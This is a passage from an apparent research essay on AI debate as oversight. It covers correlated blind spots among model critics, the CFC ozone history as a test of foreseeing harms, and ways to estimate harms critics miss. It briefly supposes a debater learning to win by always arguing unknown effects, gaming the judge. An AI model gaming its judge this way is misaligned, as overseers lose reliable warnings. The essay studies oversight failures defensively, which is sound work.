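A different model also raises different false alarms. Song attributes about 9% of the false objections from other companies' models to gaps in the reviewer's training, most often a claim that a real feature or tool did not exist. Bob might similarly insist that no such binder is on the market. The manager would then need to work out whether the gap in knowledge was Alice's or Bob's.

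### Making debaters differ where it matters

Adding more copies of one model is the easiest remedy but also the weakest. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* describes a mathematical model in which each error has its own chance of getting past a checker. Under that model, if ten critics each miss 30% of harms on average, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, about 10% of harms would get past all ten. If their misses were independent, only about one harm in 170,000 would. After the first few copies, nearly all of the remaining harms are ones that every copy is likely to miss.

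Debaters from different companies differ more, but developers would have to train both models and keep them evenly matched, whereas self-play keeps them matched automatically. Training both against the same judge may make them more alike again, because both learn whichever arguments that judge rewards.

Developers could instead start from one model and give Bob extra training data, such as journals on corrosion. Young considers such specialised training a natural setting for debate between models with different knowledge. The extra data can supply missing facts about binders, and it may also make Bob think of ageing more often. But the developers have to guess which subject matters, and the two models still share everything they learned before the extra training.

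A weaker model can sometimes contribute knowledge that a stronger one lacks. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers supplied by weaker ones. These models correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the weak model got right but that a strong model trained on the true answers got wrong. This was ordinary training, not debate, but it suggests that Bob doesn't have to be better than Alice overall to know something she doesn't.

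Tools can give the debaters evidence that doesn't depend on their training. A search engine could find the pigment paper even if neither model has read it. But if both debaters type similar queries into the same search engine, they will read the same pages and may draw the same conclusion. Knight and Leveson's students were free to consult the same reference books, as separate companies would have been. If the utility gives Bob a different database or a separately built simulation of the coating, an error in Alice's tools won't automatically affect him.

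Giving the debaters different documents as well can hide some harms from both of them. Suppose the utility divides its files at random between Alice and Bob. Half of the time, the binder paper and the pigment paper will go to different debaters, and neither debater will be able to connect them alone. If a harm depends on three papers, the chance that no debater has all three is 75%. It would be safer to give Bob all of Alice's documents and some that she lacks.

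Hiding Alice's reasoning from Bob until he has examined the coating himself might stop him from following her line of thought. Song tried something related by hiding the original request from the reviewers. The two weaker models from other companies scored two or three percentage points higher, but the strongest did not improve. Song didn't test whether the gains could be due to chance.

None of these remedies changes the question that both debaters receive. If the manager asks which coating will cost less over ten years, two unrelated models with different tools may both ignore the drinking water. Rewriting the question may not help if the same person rewrites it. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which researchers tried to make programs more diverse by using three specifications in different specification languages. One person had written all three, so they differed only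 in form.

Knight and Leveson suggest following hardware engineers, who work out how separate designs could fail together and change them to prevent it, rather than relying on luck to make them differ. Developers could similarly plant harms in test proposals, see which ones both debaters miss, and give one debater whatever data or tools would reveal them. The overlap between two critics' findings can also help estimate how many harms both missed.

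Such tests can reveal a strong correlation but can't easily rule out a weak one. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failures when the required reliability is extremely high. Suppose each debater misses 1% of harms and the correlation between their misses is only 0.1. They would both miss about 11 harms in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. A test with 1,000 planted harms would still have a one-in-three chance of finding no harm that both missed.

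## Consequences beyond everyone's present knowledge

If the water utility's manager thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a coating releases lead, the manager can ask about it and revise the estimate, but a manager who has never thought of the possibility can do neither. Economists use "unawareness" to mean never having thought of a possibility, as opposed to thinking it unlikely, and debaters can be unaware in this sense too.

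A better debater's options depend on what knowledge is missing. Bob could connect the published facts about Coating A by thinking, and he could at least ask for an experiment on Coating B's reaction with the local water. But he won't know what experiment to ask for if nobody has yet had the idea or made the observation that would suggest it.

In real cases, it is harder to tell which of these situations people were in. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a hard test because they looked safe for about forty years before they turned out to threaten the ozone layer, which shields life on land from ultraviolet light.

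### What an opponent could have said around 1930

Early refrigerators used substances such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could burn, explode or poison people if they leaked. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) recounts how a team at General Motors turned CFCs into an industrial product in the 1930s. CFCs don't burn, aren't toxic and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers made about 20,000 tonnes of the two main kinds in 1945 and more than 800,000 tonnes in 1974, by which time spray cans and foam factories used them too.

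Suppose two debaters had argued in 1930 about whether refrigerators should use CFCs, Alice for and Bob against. *Milestones in the History of Ozone*, a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, lists some of what Bob could have read. Scientists knew that ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and a new theory explained how sunlight makes and destroys it. But the theory dealt only with oxygen, so it gave Bob no reason to think about chlorine. The idea that small amounts of another substance could destroy ozone as a catalyst, without being used up, dates from 1950, according to a University at Albany timeline.

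| What the prediction about CFCs needed | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light | 1880 to 1913 |
| Sunlight makes and destroys ozone | 1930 |
| Traces of another substance can destroy ozone as a catalyst | 1950 |
| One of the main CFCs has spread through the atmosphere | 1971 to 1973 |
| Chlorine can destroy ozone as a catalyst | 1973 |

Bob could still have made one good argument, that a gas that doesn't react will stay in the air, people will release more of it every year, and nobody knows where it will end up. This is a conjecture about what a very able debater could have argued, and hindsight makes it easy. Alice would have replied that a gas that doesn't react can't do any damage wherever it ends up. Bob couldn't have answered her without working out the chemistry of chlorine in the upper atmosphere decades early.

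The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a review of past hazards, separates three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know the possible impact and its probability. Under uncertainty, they know the impact but not the probability, and under ignorance they know neither. The agency classes CFC damage to the ozone layer before 1974 as a case of ignorance. Schummer agrees that no chemist then imagined that a compound could have a property such as the ability to deplete ozone. But by 1973 the situation had changed a great deal, though nobody had yet noticed the harm.

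### How two chemists found the harm by reading

In 1971, the British scientist James Lovelock sailed from England to Antarctica with a detector that could measure gases at a few parts per trillion. A panel of experts had refused to fund him because they thought the measurement was impossible. He wanted to use CFCs to trace how air moves between the hemispheres, not to look for a hazard. He found CFC-11 in every sample. The atmosphere contained roughly as much of it as manufacturers had ever made, so hardly any had broken down.

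In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland (1995) recalls wondering whether scientists knew enough to predict what would become of the gas. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his research group, took up the question in 1973 and reasoned through it in four steps, although neither had much experience with atmospheric chemistry. Schummer writes that they needed only four months because other researchers had already published all the data.

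1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs. They don't absorb visible light, dissolve in rain or react with oxygen, so they last for decades.
2. They slowly drift up to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. Strong ultraviolet light breaks them up there and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide. This is about 1,000 times more likely than a reaction with methane, the main alternative.
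4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine to start again.

One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone this way. A tonne of CFC-11 can destroy around 100,000 tonnes of ozone if all three chlorine atoms in each molecule come free, although sunlight keeps making more ozone.

Molina and Rowland predicted in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974) that these chemicals would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. A debater with access to the same literature could very likely have made this prediction in late 1973, because Molina and Rowland did so then as newcomers to the field. As with the lead in Coating A, finding the harm required connecting published papers, though more of them. This is encouraging for debate, because it shows that a short search could reveal a global harm decades ahead.

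Molina and Rowland had no opponent to beat when they found that CFCs could deplete ozone. Rowland describes their original question, which was where CFCs go in the atmosphere, as chiefly of scientific interest. Schummer says instead that Rowland proposed from the start to find out whether CFCs could deplete ozone. Either way, the idea of damage to the ozone layer was already familiar, because the press had reported heavily since about 1970 that supersonic aircraft might cause it. Debaters in 1973 would also have had this advantage, unlike debaters in 1960.

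Alice could have objected that some undiscovered process might remove CFCs from the lower atmosphere, or that nobody had measured them in the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. Manufacturers did dispute every step of the argument, and they blamed volcanoes. In 1975, balloons collected air samples in which the amount of CFC-11 at each height closely matched the prediction. The United States banned nonessential CFC sprays in December 1978, ten years before measurements confirmed a worldwide loss of ozone. So people acted on a predicted harm before they could observe it, but they had years to check the argument, and a judge in a debate may have only minutes.

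The prediction was also wrong in some details. According to Schummer, Molina and Rowland expected faster and longer-lasting ozone loss than scientists later measured, partly because the published reaction rates they used were inaccurate. A judge who rejects any warning in which Alice finds a numerical error would have rejected this one.

### The ozone hole of 1985

By the early 1980s, experts knew that CFCs could deplete ozone but expected little change for some time. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) note that models for 30 degrees north suggested only small changes for at least another decade, and that people often accepted such results as estimates for the whole world. At Halley Bay in Antarctica, however, October ozone had fallen from 300–320 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Rowland calls the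 discovery the greatest surprise in the whole story. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by the British research funding body UKRI, even Shanklin first thought the loss might be limited to Antarctica and only of scientific interest.

Chemists later worked out the cause. During the polar night, the air over Antarctica cools to about −80°C and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from stable compounds into forms that sunlight easily breaks up. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks.

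In early 1985, before Farman and colleagues published, Bob could have used only the scientific literature to point out that the models covered one latitude. He could also have quoted Molina and Rowland's admission that they had left out "possible heterogeneous reactions of Cl atoms with particulate matter in the stratosphere", meaning reactions on the surfaces of particles. That would have identified the right gap, but not the specific chemistry missing from it. Some relevant work was available, since Rowland cites a 1982 paper on sightings of polar clouds and a 1984 conference paper on reactions of this kind. A brilliant reader might have predicted the ozone hole from this work, but that is conjecture. Rowland's earliest reference for one important step, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, is from 1987.

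Bob would have needed much less brilliance if he had had access to raw data. A NASA satellite had measured ozone over Antarctica since 1978, but its operators seem to have mistaken the unusually low values for errors. He could also have examined measurements made in the Swiss village of Arosa since 1931. As late as 1985, statistical studies of northern stations seemed to show no significant loss. In 1986, Rowland and Neil Harris split the Arosa record into twelve monthly series and found that several autumn and winter months had less ozone after 1970. Analysts who treated the record as one series had missed the change because ozone levels were stable in summer and varied widely in winter.

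Bob still couldn't have proved in 1985, however long the debate, why the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing. Scientists proposed changes in air circulation, natural chemistry and industrial chlorine as causes, and it took expeditions to decide between them. On 23 August 1987, a research aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide over Antarctica but almost no loss of ozone. By 16 September, with chlorine monoxide still high, about two thirds of the ozone was gone.

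A developer who asks whether debate "could have found" a harm has to say what information the debaters may consult. In early 1985, somebody with the satellite records had evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole but had not yet connected it, while somebody with only the published models could hardly have imagined the hole.

### Why silence arouses no suspicion

Sellers who can prove facts about their products often have to reveal even the bad ones. Suppose that binders last 5, 10, 20 or 40 years, all equally common, and that a seller can prove how long its own lasts. A buyer who hears nothing expects the average, about 19 years, so sellers with 20-year and 40-year binders reveal how long theirs last. The buyer then knows that a silent seller's binder lasts 5 or 10 years, 7.5 on average, so sellers with 10-year binders reveal this too. Any seller who is still silent must have a 5-year binder.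 Economists call this unravelling.

In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show that information is fully disclosed when everyone is aware of everything relevant, but may not be when someone isn't. They assume cautious players, who don't completely rule out any strategy that a sensible opponent might still use. This caution doesn't help with a possibility that a player has never conceived of.

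In the binder example, unravelling starts when the buyer notices that the seller hasn't said how long the binder lasts. A buyer who has never thought about binders ageing won't notice this. They ask about price, smell and drying time, get full and honest answers, and have no reason to think anything is missing. The seller with the 5-year binder can stay silent and get the same price as the seller with the 40-year one. Schipper (2017) describes an experiment in which quality has two dimensions and some buyers are unaware of one. The theory predicts that disclosure will unravel only when buyers know about both.

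An opponent who knows of the harm and gains from stating it improves on this. If Bob knows that binders age, a single sentence from him can make the manager suspicious of everything Alice hasn't said about ageing, which restores the pressure on her to disclose it. But when neither debater knows of the harm, the manager is in the same position as the unaware buyer. The same is true when both know of a common harm but neither gains by raising it, so the manager doesn't wonder why nobody has mentioned the monthly test.

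A careful manager might sensibly accept that a coating can have harms nobody has imagined. Debaters who have no chance of stating such a harm won't mention it whether or not it exists, so the debate shouldn't change how likely the manager thinks it is.

### Winning by arguing that nobody knows

Bob can warn about the unknown without naming a harm by arguing that ignorance is justified. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this argument if it succeeds, and they use a board game limited to 100 moves to explain how an opponent could contest it. Alice claims that the game will last too long for anybody to know who wins. The debaters then play it, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to win quickly. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has justified it.

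A debater can challenge pleas about coatings in a similar way if they are specific. Bob might say that the longest test of Coating A lasted five years, while the pipes will stay in use for fifty. Alice can refute this by citing a longer test. But she can't refute the claim that the coating might cause a problem nobody has thought of, because that is true of every coating.

Bob could recommend coating a single street first, so a justified plea doesn't have to lead to a rejection. Suppose coating all the pipes now is worth $10 million, but an unimagined harm would cost $60 million. The trial delays most of the benefit, so it is worth only $8 million if all goes well. If the harm appears, the utility stops and loses $1 million. With a 5% chance of such a harm, coating everything is worth $7 million on average (10 − 0.05 × 60), and the trial is worth about $7.6 million (0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 1).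 With a 1% chance, coating everything is worth $9.4 million and the trial about $7.9 million. The trial is the better choice when the chance of harm is above about 4%.

Neither debater can name the harm, but they can argue about the percentage. Bob might check what share of the coatings that passed a five-year test caused trouble later. If it was one in ten, he has a good case for the trial, and if it was one in 500, Alice should win.

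A trial can reveal only harms that appear in the place and time it covers. If one city had used CFCs for eight years while the rest of the world waited, its inhabitants would have noticed nothing, because CFCs spread between the hemispheres in about 15 months and do their damage at high altitude over decades.

Monitoring can reveal harms of this kind even when its designers had another purpose. The station at Halley Bay dates from an international research programme of 1957–58, and nobody installed its ozone instrument to check on CFCs. Lovelock's measurements also began as a study of moving air. These cases are a good argument for broad, long-running measurements, which the European Environment Agency recommends as a response to ignorance. But somebody also has to take strange readings seriously, which apparently didn't happen with the satellite.

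Monitoring helps much less if people can't undo what they have done. Estimates from 1995 put the average atmospheric lifetimes of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, at 50 and 102 years. By then governments had agreed to phase out production, but Rowland still expected large springtime ozone losses over Antarctica until at least the middle of the 21st century. The European Environment Agency suggests treating both persistence and a tendency to build up in living things as warning signs in themselves. This would have given Bob a better argument in 1930. He could have said that people can stop an ammonia leak and air the room, but nobody could retrieve CFCs if they turned out to be harmful.

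Even so, it isn't obvious that he should have won. Ammonia refrigerators carried known risks of poisoning and explosion, and a judge who banned every persistent substance would have kept them in people's homes. The agency also warns that too much precaution prevents useful inventions and research. A fair judge in 1930 might have allowed CFCs in sealed refrigerators and refused them in spray cans, which release all of their gas. That too is conjecture, and nobody in 1930 could have calculated how much difference that ruling would make.

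A debater could argue against any proposal that it may have effects nobody has studied. This applies even to doing nothing, since old pipes may have such effects too. If this argument won half of all debates and Bob's ordinary objections won 40%, he would learn in training to use it every time and would have no reason to read about binders. The judge might require him to explain why less is unknown about his own option and which observation would settle the matter. With CFCs, the right observation was to look for traces of the gas in remote air, but experts still thought this was impossible four decades after CFCs were introduced. The rule would therefore keep debates useful, but the judge would reject some justified warnings. None of the experiments with trained critics tested such a rule.

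### Estimating what the critics missed

The utility can't list the harms its critics missed, but it may be able to estimate how many there are. Software engineers have the same problem when they need to know how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program. They have used two methods, both similar to ways of counting fish in a lake.

One way to estimate how many harms the critics miss is to plant known harms and count how many they find. Suppose the utility plants 40 harms in test proposals and the critics raise 30 of them. The estimated probability that they mention a harm is then 75%, give or take about seven percentage points for chance. If the critics also raise 15 harms that nobody planted, those are probably three quarters of all the unplanted harms, so the total would be 20, with five still unseen.

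The calculation assumes that real harms are as easy to find as planted ones. People tend to plant the kinds of harm they already know about, which critics have also read about. If the critics find 75% of planted harms but only 25% of real ones, the 15 real harms they raised come from a total of 60, and 45 remain unfound instead of five.

The other method uses the overlap between two critics who work separately, so nobody has to plant anything. Suppose one critic finds 20 harms, the other finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The second critic found half of the first critic's harms. If that critic also found about half of all the harms there are, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is 30. In general, the estimate is

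N = n₁ × n₂ / b

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each critic found and b is the number that both found. Between them, the critics found 25 different harms (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unseen.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If there are 100 harms and two independent critics each find 50, they will have about 25 in common, and the formula correctly gives 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they will have about 40 in common, and the formula gives 62.5. The critics have found 60 different harms, so the utility concludes that only two or three remain when 40 do.

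Song's experiment can be used to check the formula, because the researcher planted all 150 errors. One model found 56 errors and the other found 64, with 35 in common. The formula therefore estimates a total of about 102, which would leave only 17 errors that neither model found. The actual number was 65.

The estimate can also be too high. If the utility asks one critic to read about binders and the other about pumps, they will find few of the same harms even if both are thorough. Invented harms also raise the estimate. Suppose that in the example with 20 and 15 harms, each critic made up five, and that all ten shared harms are real. The real counts are then 15 and ten, and the formula gives 15, all of which the critics have already found. Somebody therefore has to remove the invented harms before using the formula, and decide when two differently worded warnings describe the same harm.

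The utility would have to collect the data outside ordinary debates, because critics that each name only their best objection, as Kenton and colleagues instructed theirs to do, leave almost nothing to compare. Each critic would need to write a full list of objections before seeing the other's. A model that has learned to win with one strong objection may be poor at writing such lists, so the result might not show how it behaves in a debate.

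Neither method covers harms that no critic could find. If there were another 30 such harms in the first overlap example, the critics would still find 20 and 15, with ten in common, and the formula would still give 30, although the true total was 60. If two chemists reviewing CFCs in 1930 had listed the same four minor hazards, the formula would have given a total of four. Planted harms have the same limitation, because nobody in 1930 could have planted chlorine's damage to the ozone layer.

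Researchers could go some way beyond this by training a model only on text from before 1974 and having two copies debate whether to keep making CFCs. If Bob raised the danger to ozone, and didn't raise similar alarms about chemicals that turned out to be safe, this would be good evidence that debaters can connect published facts about a harm nobody has named. Repeating the test with text from before 1950 or 1930 would replace some of the conjecture about what an ideal opponent could have said. Much less text survives from those years, though, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak. The researchers could also only test for harms that somebody eventually discovered, which may be easier to find than those still unknown.
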